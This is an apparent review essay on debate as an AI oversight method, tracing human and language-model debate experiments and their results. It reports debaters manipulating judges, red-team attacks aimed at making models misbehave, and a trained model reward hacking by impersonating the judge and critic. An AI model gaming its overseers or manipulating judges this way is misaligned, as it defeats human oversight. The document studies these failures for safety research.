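Barnes also saw a need for human experiments on a problem unrelated to hidden flaws. Her team had assumed that judges would follow their instructions, but a debater might persuade a judge to ignore them. She said that teams in American policy debate, a style of school and university debating, sometimes argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for them, instead of arguing that their answer is true. She and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had considered a cruder case in which a debater tells judges they will suffer horribly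 if they choose the other side. She suggested running several rounds of tests in which people try to follow instructions while something tries to talk them out of it, and she expected many alignment methods to face the same problem.

A group that had already learned to recruit and screen judges was well placed to run those tests. This seems a stronger reason to have kept experimenting with people than the arguments about icebergs, although it is really a reason to start a new project with the same staff.

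### Ngo's defence of debate

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) called debate "probably the most exciting existing safety research direction", a big change from his first impression. He had discussed the work with the OpenAI team, who thanked him in the December report, and he ended his post by explaining why their negative result had not discouraged him.

Ngo thought the physics puzzles were an unusually hard test. They are deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. People who can solve a puzzle one way often can't assess a different solution, as happened to Barnes with the two water pipes. Ngo suggested that experts might need only a few weeks of practice on everyday physics to refute the misleading arguments. This is the closest he came to proposing another experiment with people, and it would have been easy to try.

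Practice might not remove the problem, though. An obfuscated argument needs a sub-claim that neither debater can judge, and a dishonest debater who has practised just as much can look for a more obscure one. Practice would help if few such sub-claims remain for people who know everyday physics well, but the team had no data on that.

Ngo also suggested letting debaters make testable predictions. He wrote that people tried to make progress by arguing for thousands of years and learned little except in mathematics, and that the scientific and industrial revolutions came soon after they began to rely on predictions as well. Predictions could help in the formal logic example, where the honest debater is stuck because nobody knows whether the even-odds statement A is true. If a measurement could settle A, it would show which half of the argument contains the flaw, and another measurement could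 settle the next even-odds statement in that half. Ten such measurements would be enough to find the one false claim among 1,024.

This only works when someone can measure whether the statement is true. Ngo expected this to be possible in the most important cases, because harmful actions have consequences that people can verify. Many do have such consequences, but a plan that turns harmful only at a late stage could pass every earlier check.

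He also thought the OpenAI team had asked too much of debate by trying to get at everything a model knows. People can't put all their knowledge into words even when they are trying to help, because much of it is trained intuition. A method that reliably extracted part of a model's knowledge would still be useful. To prevent a disaster, judges need to notice that a plan is catastrophic, which should be easier than settling every subtle question about it.

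The rest of Ngo's case is about the uses of debate. He expected systems that only answer questions to be very valuable, because most of the value of a scientific advance lies in the ideas and because such systems could help researchers work out how to build safe agents. He also thought that all of these systems should be skilled at debate, since people would in any case question powerful systems about their plans and check the answers with other systems. He was less sure that debate could remove unsafe goals a model had learned earlier in training, though he knew of no other method that could.

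In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raised an objection that has nothing to do with obfuscated arguments. Human judgement, he wrote, is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". Suppose a judge's rating of an argument, U, is its true quality, V, plus an error, D:

U = V + D

If an item's score is its true quality plus an error, searching for the highest score tends to find an item with high true quality but also a large error. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 10. An item that scores 11 then has, on average, a true quality of only 1 and an error of 10. A stronger debater searches more widely and is more likely to find the kinds of argument that people judge least accurately.

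Another commenter replied that judges might do better if they saw only one small step at a time, as in OpenAI's structured debates. Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's argument, but hoped debate would raise the complexity of the arguments people can judge reliably, and would fail only after helping researchers find a better method. He had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

Yudkowsky's objection and part of Ngo's case both count against running more debates between people. A human debater searches far less hard than a powerful AI system would, so no experiment with people could show whether judges can withstand such a system. Ngo argued that one line of debate can stand for a whole tree of arguments only if the debaters can model the rest of the tree, and that people aren't clever enough to do this reliably. He thought a better comparison was a debate in which each side can consult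 a large team of experts before every statement. That makes the failures of human debaters weaker evidence against debate, but it also makes human debaters a poor way to study it. Ngo never says that OpenAI should have continued the experiments, and his post supports work on debate in general more than work on debates between people.

### Irving's case for waiting

Irving was ahead of the technology when he joined OpenAI in 2017, two years before the release of GPT-2, one of the first language models to attract wide attention, as Quanta Magazine recounts. By 2022 he was at DeepMind and had much larger models to work with, Gopher and Chinchilla. He told AXRP that he was "building up towards" debate but had not yet implemented the full system, with long, multi-round debates. He mentioned the obstacle that Barnes and Christiano had not known how to overcome, but did not treat it as decisive.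 He thought most of the major uncertainties about debate were still open because nobody had yet built the full system.

His idea of debate had also broadened, and in its most general sense now meant models that criticise themselves. He was confident that such models would come, but less confident about the rules that should surround them. He no longer thought the judge should be silent, as in the 2018 paper, because people need to ask questions and say what they have understood so far. Debaters who want to win have a reason to encourage this, since they would rather learn halfway through that the judge has misunderstood them than find out from the verdict.

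Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that this would give a malicious debater more information it could use to manipulate the judge. Irving answered that he wouldn't feel safe if people's only protection from a debater was its ignorance of the judge. He wanted honesty to be the best strategy even when the debaters understood the judge well.

Three of his projects supplied parts that a working debate would need.

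The first part was an opponent that can find faults. In a project led by Ethan Perez, one copy of Gopher wrote perhaps a million questions intended to make another copy misbehave. A classifier picked out answers that looked bad, and people could then check that smaller set, so false alarms didn't matter much. The researchers could aim the attacks at a particular kind of failure, such as leaking private information. They used the same model on both sides so that the attacker would have the same abilities as its target, as in a debate between two copies of one model. Irving called this a very primitive example of the self-play in debate, because only the attacker was trained while its target stayed fixed, but it worked on the first try. However, it depended on a classifier that could recognise a bad answer, and nobody can recognise the bad step in an obfuscated argument.

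GopherCite was meant to give debates more facts to end on. A debate has to finish with a fact that the judge can check, and common knowledge doesn't cover many subjects. GopherCite runs a Google search, reads a page, writes a short answer and quotes a passage word for word to support it. The model learns from people's judgements of whether the passage supports the answer. Irving said in the interview that human raters accepted 80% of its answers on one set of questions and 67% on part of another, harder set. The second figure rose to 80% when the system was allowed to skip a third of the questions in the harder set.

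Raters can accept a false answer, because they only check that it is plausible and that the passage supports it. Filan pointed out that this rewards the model for finding evidence that sounds convincing. Irving agreed that a single quotation isn't enough. He planned to let an opponent respond with other quotations, which would make the system much more like a debate.

The last part was a way to use human time well. A reward model, trained to stand in for the human judge, would decide most of the training debates. Irving and Adam Gleave wanted the model to flag the cases where its prediction was uncertain, so that people could judge those themselves. It also has to identify uncertain cases where asking would gain little, such as a question that a person would answer differently depending on their mood. The answer is then like a coin about to be tossed. A coin lying covered on a table has the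 same even odds of being heads, but somebody could look at it and find out.

The usual way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several models and see where they disagree, but this takes too much compute when each one has 70 billion parameters, as Chinchilla does. Changing only some of the parameters takes less compute but works less well. In Irving and Gleave's tests, the reward models were well calibrated overall, but the uncertainty that more data could have reduced was only weakly related to their errors. Irving called the paper a partial negative result and expected somebody to solve the problem eventually.

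He insisted on real language because of what he had learned at OpenAI. He, Christiano and Amodei had worked on safety methods as thought experiments and small mathematical models until they needed to try them in language, since that is how people talk through problems. They began with summaries of articles, wrongly assuming that a summary depends only on the article. A good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and in one dataset many of the summaries converted sums of money into another currency, using rates that the writers had looked up elsewhere. Problems of this kind could come to light with GopherCite because people could ask whatever they wanted and the model could look up what it needed, whereas in a toy setting the designer has already decided what information is relevant.

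Other researchers also thought that debate had been waiting for better models. Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 and later co-led its superalignment team (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). In a public discussion of that team's plans, he guessed that debate had gone quiet because few people wanted to do more toy tasks or human-only experiments, and because language models weren't yet good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. Christiano, one of the two people who ended the human experiments, wrote in the same discussion that he regretted working with GPT-3 on methods that break questions into parts, because it "was premature". In autumn 2023, researchers at Anthropic were still asking whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate.

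If this is right, stopping did little harm, because the next useful step was not yet available. But waiting doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. None of Irving's three projects tested whether a model can find the flaw in one, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from UK AISI, where Irving later became chief scientist, still lists a solution to them among the things debate needs. OpenAI also already had GPT-3, so it is odd to describe the team as waiting for models. Barnes said on AXRP that one could train GPT-3 further to debate. If she was right, some of the waiting was unnecessary, though on Leike and Christiano's view the attempt would have taught them little.

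### Where the three views part

The case that the stop was premature depends most on whether human debaters can stand in for models. Barnes thought researchers would learn more when human debaters succeeded at arguing dishonestly than when they failed. Irving's plans kept people in the experiments mainly as judges. In 2022 he was hiring a cognitive scientist because writing instructions that judges understand had become a research problem of its own. Anyone who thinks the OpenAI team should have continued has to explain what researchers could still have learned from human debaters in particular.

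Researchers also disagree about how much the obfuscated argument showed. Barnes and Christiano took it as a limit on what debate can verify, although Barnes admitted that the evidence was weak. Ngo thought it might have more to do with hard physics puzzles and an overambitious goal. Irving considered it one unsolved problem in a method that nobody had yet built. If Barnes and Christiano were right, more knowledgeable debaters should still fail to find the flaws, while Ngo would expect practice and measurements to help a great deal.

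The remaining dispute is over what else the researchers could have done. Barnes and Christiano preferred to look for ways to trust what a model has learned from data, but in April 2021 this was more a direction than a programme. Barnes said they had no version of imitative generalisation, the main proposal, that seemed likely to work. Asked what she was doing instead of debate, she said she was "trying to figure out what exactly I should be doing", along with assorted strategy work and a few small machine learning experiments. At least for Barnes, another few months of human debates would have taken time from this work. Christiano was starting a research organisation, so his time was probably harder to spare.

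## What debates between people could show without language models

The case for continuing in 2021 depends on what researchers could still learn from debates between people. Before the OpenAI team began running such debates, Irving and Amanda Askell wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that research on how people interact with alignment methods "should not be held back by the limitations of existing machine learning." They proposed having people play the part of the AI systems, much as interface designers do in "Wizard of Oz" tests, where a hidden person does the work of a machine not yet built.

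After the OpenAI team stopped in 2020, Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) ran experiments of this kind. It published two studies in 2022 that found no benefit from debate and one in 2023 that found a clear benefit. People wrote the arguments in all three, although the 2023 study also tried GPT-4 as a debater. These studies are the closest available evidence of what the OpenAI team might have found if it had continued.

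### Arguments that did not help the judge

All three studies took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions the NYU group had collected about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. People who read the whole story usually answer correctly, but people who skim it for a minute often don't. The researchers cut each question's four answers down to the right one and a tempting wrong one.

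For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories. For each question, a writer had to defend one of the two answers in at most 500 characters and pick one to three supporting quotes. The researchers didn't tell the writers which answers were correct. For each judge who chose their answer, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

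The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds for each question and could search the whole story. They alternated between seeing the story alone, with both sides' quotes, and with both the quotes and the arguments. The quotes helped the judges, but adding the arguments didn't help them further.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* mistakenly says that language models supplied the arguments in a 2022 study, apparently this one. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) explained that skilled people with good incentives wrote them, because models were still weak on long texts and arguments written by people would give better evidence of whether the approach was promising. If models had written the arguments, the failure might only have shown that the models of 2022 argued badly.

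Neither writer in this study could answer the other, so it tested only the opening of a debate. Christiano commented under Bowman's post that he strongly suspected debates with more turns could handle these questions, and that he would change his mind quite a lot about debate if they couldn't. Later that year the group added a turn in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Freelance writers wrote a rebuttal to each of the existing arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, again with the story open. Judges could also abstain, and the payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure.

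| What the judge could see | Correct, one turn | Correct, two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% | not tested |
| Story and quotes | 72.3–74.0% | 74.8% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 67.7–71.7% | 72.2% |

The one-turn column gives ranges because accuracy depended on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. They chose it because it had fooled hurried readers, because careful readers had named it the best decoy, or for both reasons. On the roughly half of questions that met both criteria, judges were right 73.3% of the time with quotes and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. Each figure comes from about 2,200 judgements or more. Chance could easily produce the 1.6-point gap between them, but it is unlikely to explain the 5.3 points that the quotes added.

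The two-turn study also found no significant effect of the arguments. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were 75% sure, wrong answers fell to about 13% whether or not judges saw the arguments. With only 16 judges, the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the rebuttals responded to the argument they were supposed to answer, so poor writing was not obviously to blame. But judges may have given the arguments little attention. In the one-turn study, the typical judge took 54 seconds when given the story and quotes, and 57 seconds when also given two arguments. Either they skimmed the arguments or they read them instead of searching the story. Of 91 of these judges surveyed, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments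 because they didn't trust them.

### Debates that did help

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Two debaters who had read it each defended one of the two answers, writing up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes. Software checked and highlighted the quotes, so the judge knew they were genuine. Between turns, the judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer, and chose whether to continue.

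Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the NYU debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. They earned an hourly wage whatever the result and competed for places on a leaderboard.

In one debate, the question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge started at 50% for each answer and moved to 70% for the wrong one after the opening statements. The judge then pressed the dishonest debater to quote the whole scene of the arms sale, which included Pashkov pocketing the Cubans' invoice. The honest debater quoted a later line in which he leaves the invoice in a stolen car. The judge finished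 at 99% for the right answer.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so judges had the same amount to read per round. On the question about Pashkov, a judge who heard only a consultant defending the wrong answer answered incorrectly. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but kept human judges.

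| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Approximate 95% interval | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 78–90% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 65–83% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 69–87% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 71–89% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The intervals follow from the rounded accuracies and the number of sessions. The judge's score was

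S = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who enters 50% and leaves at once scores −1. One who continues twice and then gives the right answer 99% scores about −0.11, but giving the wrong answer 99% after the same two rounds costs about 6.7 points. On average, judges in three of the four formats would have scored better by entering 50% and leaving. Only human debate beat that, and not by much. Bowman reported in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of the human debates, after months in which the students came in for several hours a week.

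The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.0487 after allowing for differences between judges). The data are consistent with a true advantage anywhere from almost zero to about 20 points. The timing of the sessions may also have favoured debate. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy format until June, when the participants had a lot of practice at debate and little at consultancy.

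Debate's advantage over consultancy plausibly comes from the opponent, who can supply evidence that a dishonest consultant withholds. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Mistakes in human debates had other causes. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of them, and the judge had stopped after a single round in 25%. These percentages of mistakes are rough because they are based on only about 25 mistakes in each format.

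As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. It also quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and more than a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. The researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy.

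### Why the results differ

The studies of 2022 and 2023 disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the best quotes from both sides. Michael and colleagues compared two opposed experts with one who may be lying, and never showed judges the quotes without the arguments. Part of debate's advantage in 2023 could therefore have come from the quotes, since an honest debater chose half of them in every debate, while only half the consultancies had an honest expert. The amount quoted can't explain the advantage, because consultants revealed more of the story (5.8% on average, against 3.5% in debates).

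Hiding the story from judges must also have made a large difference. Judges in 2022 could search the story themselves, and they got around two thirds of the questions right with no other help. Michael and colleagues suspected that these judges learned more from skimming than from the arguments and so paid them little attention. In 2023 nearly all judges started close to 50% and could learn about the story only from the debaters.

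Michael and colleagues also pointed to the open-ended length of their debates. A debater who knows that the opponent can always reply has a reason to avoid claims that are easy to rebut. But the number of turns alone explains little. Adding a rebuttal didn't help in 2022, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues' study of trained models, judges were equally accurate after one turn or two.

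The judge's freedom to ask questions probably mattered more. In pilot debates without it, judges stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. The judge in the Pashkov debate would probably not have seen the first mention of the invoice without demanding it.

Practice and incentives may have contributed too. The NYU participants met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, and the researchers told each judge the right answer after every debate. The Mechanical Turk workers also learned at once whether they had been right, but their accuracy rose by only about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten. They earned 15 cents for each judgement plus 40 cents if it was correct, which gave them a reason to work quickly. The debaters in 2023 had more experience arguing,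 and their scores depended on how much probability the judge gave their answer. The writers in 2022 earned several times more for a successful lie than for a successful true argument. No study changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### What a team could have done in 2021

The human part of the 2023 study needed stories, questions, a website and people who argue well. QuALITY came out only at the end of 2021, but its stories were already in the public domain. The human debates used only about 110 different questions, which a small team could have written and checked. OpenAI already had contractors who had taken part in debates and, according to Barnes and Christiano's acknowledgements, a web interface for running them. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results. A team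 that began in January 2021 could have had a similar result by the end of that year, almost two years before the NYU group published its own.

Language models were not a realistic alternative to people for this task. In December 2023 Bowman said his group had used people because language models nine months earlier could only just begin to answer questions about such long stories. Those who think debate was set aside prematurely are therefore right that useful work was possible without capable language models. Irving and Askell's advice to go ahead with people remained sound for at least two years after the OpenAI team stopped following it.

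But the OpenAI team had already tried a version of this experiment. In 2019 Barnes and colleagues ran debates in which the debaters could read a whole text but the judge saw only limited quotes. They moved to physics puzzles partly because those require the judge to follow unfamiliar and confusing concepts, which they thought debate would have to handle. In a comment under Bowman's post, Barnes wrote that they had concluded they didn't expect debate to work robustly on texts, mainly because of questions about what a story implies without stating it. Readers often pick up such implications from style and word choice, and can't explain afterwards what gave them the impression. Evidence can also be spread over ten quotes that each prove little, and the honest debater then has to judge how much they prove together.

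Bowman replied that his group had accepted that debate would give wrong results in some cases that matter. It wanted to find the kinds of question on which debate usually works, and to learn whether debate ends in a draw when it fails. An accuracy of 84% misses the OpenAI team's 90% target, though perhaps narrowly. Because some of the questions had faulty answers, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%. Every judge in the better half scored at least 90%, but choosing the best judges after seeing the results inevitably makes them look more accurate than they are.

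Repeating the 2023 study in 2021 would therefore have shown that debate helps on some questions, which the OpenAI team had not claimed to disprove. It would have done much less to address the worry that made the team stop. Michael and colleagues reported that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates, and their task gives a good reason for this. The debaters knew more than the judge because they had read the story. Once the judge saw the right passage, as in the Pashkov debate, following the argument took no special skill, whereas a quote can't usually settle a dispute in physics. An obfuscated argument also needs a claim that neither debater can assess, and two people who have both read a short story will find few such claims.

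The stories are also too short for the kind of argument that the OpenAI team couldn't overcome. The average story has about 27,700 characters, and the two debaters can together quote up to 500 per round. After about 55 rounds they could have quoted the whole story, and as Bowman pointed out, the judge could then ignore the debate and read the story. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debaters have to be better than the judge in some respect, and that in later tests with models they were better informed. A task that depends on reasoning might go differently.

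People could have tested that too. Bowman described GPQA, a newer set of questions written by people with doctoral-level training in biology, chemistry or physics. Specialists in the same field can answer them, but scientists from other fields do badly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Two chemists could debate such a question in front of a physicist without any AI. This would have cost more than hiring student debaters, but it was possible in 2021 and would have been a much better test of obfuscation than debates about stories. Bowman's group hoped to use GPQA for debates between models once the models were good enough. An OpenAI team that had continued with human debaters would have needed to choose an experiment like this to learn much about its own problem. The published NYU studies don't show how it would have turned out.

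### Where people are poor stand-ins

Cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent, is hard to imitate with people. Under the 2019 rules, a debater could put the same question to an earlier version of the opponent about ten times and show the judge the most revealing answer. A model can be run ten times from a saved state, but doing this with people would take something like ten teammates who share the opponent's understanding of the argument and know nothing of what happened later. The OpenAI team had only one teammate on each side, who may have understood the argument differently, so a contradiction between the two people was much weaker evidence of dishonesty than one between two copies of the same debater.

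People also can't practise as much as a model can. The 413 sessions in the 2023 study took about seven months to collect, and the average person was in about 43 of them. A model learning by self-play could quickly complete that many debates and then thousands more, adjusting after each one. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their students may have missed, or abandoned too soon, dishonest strategies that would defeat debate. They couldn't find them by reading the transcripts, because they would have had to invent each one and guess whether it would fool the judge. They thought that pushing debaters hard enough to find out whether such strategies exist might be practical only with AI systems.

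Human debaters can't match the skill of a superhuman system, so experiments with them can at most compare weaker debaters with stronger ones and see whether judges' accuracy rises or falls. Michael and colleagues did this by treating GPT-4 as the weaker debater. When people replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, as supporters of debate would hope. Neither change is statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill, since its makers had trained it to be helpful and honest. Two levels of ability, neither superhuman, are a weak basis for predicting what happens when the debaters are far more capable than the judge.

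## What capable language models added

OpenAI already had a language model that could write fluent paragraphs while its team was still running debates between people. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, and a method for training models to debate was available. Barnes pointed out on AXRP in April 2021 that debaters could learn from people's verdicts, much as models had learned to write summaries from human feedback.

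But training is useful only if the debaters can follow and answer an opponent, and if the judge can decide thousands of debates without falling for tricks. Models could argue well enough for experiments by early 2024, but judging is still the weaker part in 2026.

### Models that can argue

Anthropic's first attempts at debate failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. In 2023, Anthropic researchers tried again with models at the level of Claude 2 and made the task easier. They used questions about the QuALITY stories and hid the story from the judge. Each debater wrote only an opening statement, without seeing its opponent's, and tried to answer the objections it expected. Software marked which quotes were genuine.

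Both debaters were copies of one model. After each debate, training made the model more likely to produce the argument the judge preferred and less likely to produce the other, by an amount that depended on the strength of the preference. The judge, also a model, learned from the correct answers to 1,586 training questions. On 500 other questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, so reading the arguments added almost 11 points, up from about 6.

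Since the debaters and the judge learned together, this rise doesn't show that better arguments helped. The researchers tested for that effect by comparing debaters of different strengths and found no strong sign of it. When one debater was stronger than the other, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which of them had the right answer. The update attributes the missing effect to the models' limits.

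Akbir Khan and colleagues published clearer results in February 2024 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also hid the story from the judges, but their debaters argued over several rounds. Quanta Magazine reports that model judges chose correctly 76% of the time after hearing persuasive debaters, and 54% without a debate. Khan's team did not retrain the debaters to make them persuasive, but generated several arguments at a time and kept the one the judge found most convincing, though Quanta describes the debaters as trained to persuade. According to Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate also beat consultancy with human judges, who were not overconfident.

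Khan's team also found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, and less accurate as consultants got more persuasive. Michael warned that the consultancy result is partly due to a judge that accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so such a judge will be right about half the time, whatever the consultant's skill. The debate result doesn't have this problem. Michael told Quanta that the models had become "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results."

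### Judges that can see the problem

If researchers hide the story from the judge, the debaters always know something the judge needs. A superhuman system might instead differ from its judge mainly in reasoning ability, with both looking at the same problem. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including college-level maths and science.

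They compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering the question alone. Debate did better than consultancy, though by a smaller margin than in the studies that hid a story from the judge. Where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat the judge's own answer. Michael lists GPQA, the set of expert-written science questions that Bowman had hoped to use, among the tasks with no positive result. Quanta wrote that debate "always led to more accuracy", which fits only the comparison with consultancy.

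Comparing debate with the judge's unaided answer is a harder test than comparing it with consultancy. A judge who listens to a consultant may do worse than a judge with no help, so debate may beat consultancy only because the opposing debater limits how much a dishonest one can mislead the judge. The judge may still have learned nothing it couldn't have worked out alone.

By 2026, some models were giving useful help even when the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 abstract grid puzzles. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic says whether the solution is correct. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

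The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. This measure gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
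| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it.

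Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. They also found that a judge's general ability did not predict whether it would benefit from debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update that added mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) wrote instead that the judge has to be above a capability threshold. Five pairings are too few to choose between these explanations, and the researchers treat theirs as a hypothesis.

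The critic could also agree with the proposer, and both could win. This setup is closer to asking for a second opinion than to the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, judges did just as well.

### People and models as judges

People may benefit from debates that don't help weaker models. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words. Each human judge chose a claim, read one debate and chose again. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic airliners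 had never existed. Model judges followed the same procedure, and the table shows their results when they weren't told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
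| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The result for people is encouraging but weaker than the paper's title suggests. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68% for their accuracy after the debate, so they may have done no better than guessing. Judges who talked to a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate looks much better than consultancy partly because its judges happened to start lower, and the nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could easily be chance.

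Most of the model judges were already accurate without a debate, so debate had little room to help them. The cases where debate lowered accuracy are more worrying. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. The debate seems to have reinforced the belief it started with.

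Combining judges helped people but not models. Pooling human votes and giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No pooling method significantly improved the accuracy of model judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the debate and had to agree, the group did worse than a vote. Most of the drop came from groups in which two of the three judges had been given the true belief. Accuracy in those groups fell from 92.6% before discussion to 81.9% after.

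### Models trained to win

Debate was meant to supply a training signal, so researchers also need to know what happens to the debaters when winning earns a reward.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, debated stories hidden from the judge. The starting model won 31% of its rounds against other versions of itself, and the fully trained one won 67%. Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge sided with them 50% of the time, up from 36%. Michael, who worked on the study, said in his 2024 talk that debate was the only method the team tried in which a stronger model made the judge significantly more accurate. Anthropic had looked for this effect in 2023 and did not find it.

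The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could improve its arguments but not its choice of answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues let the model find its own answer. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) One debater, Alice, solves a competition-style maths problem, and the other, Bob, writes a critique arguing that she is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges the exchange eight times. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. One model plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge stays fixed. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress.

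In the comparison without Bob, the judge's rewards kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task well. Alice had learned to add text in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob, and she did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

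With Bob present, Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines, but the gap was only 4.7 points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, which seems right. Someone training a model on a task without known answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

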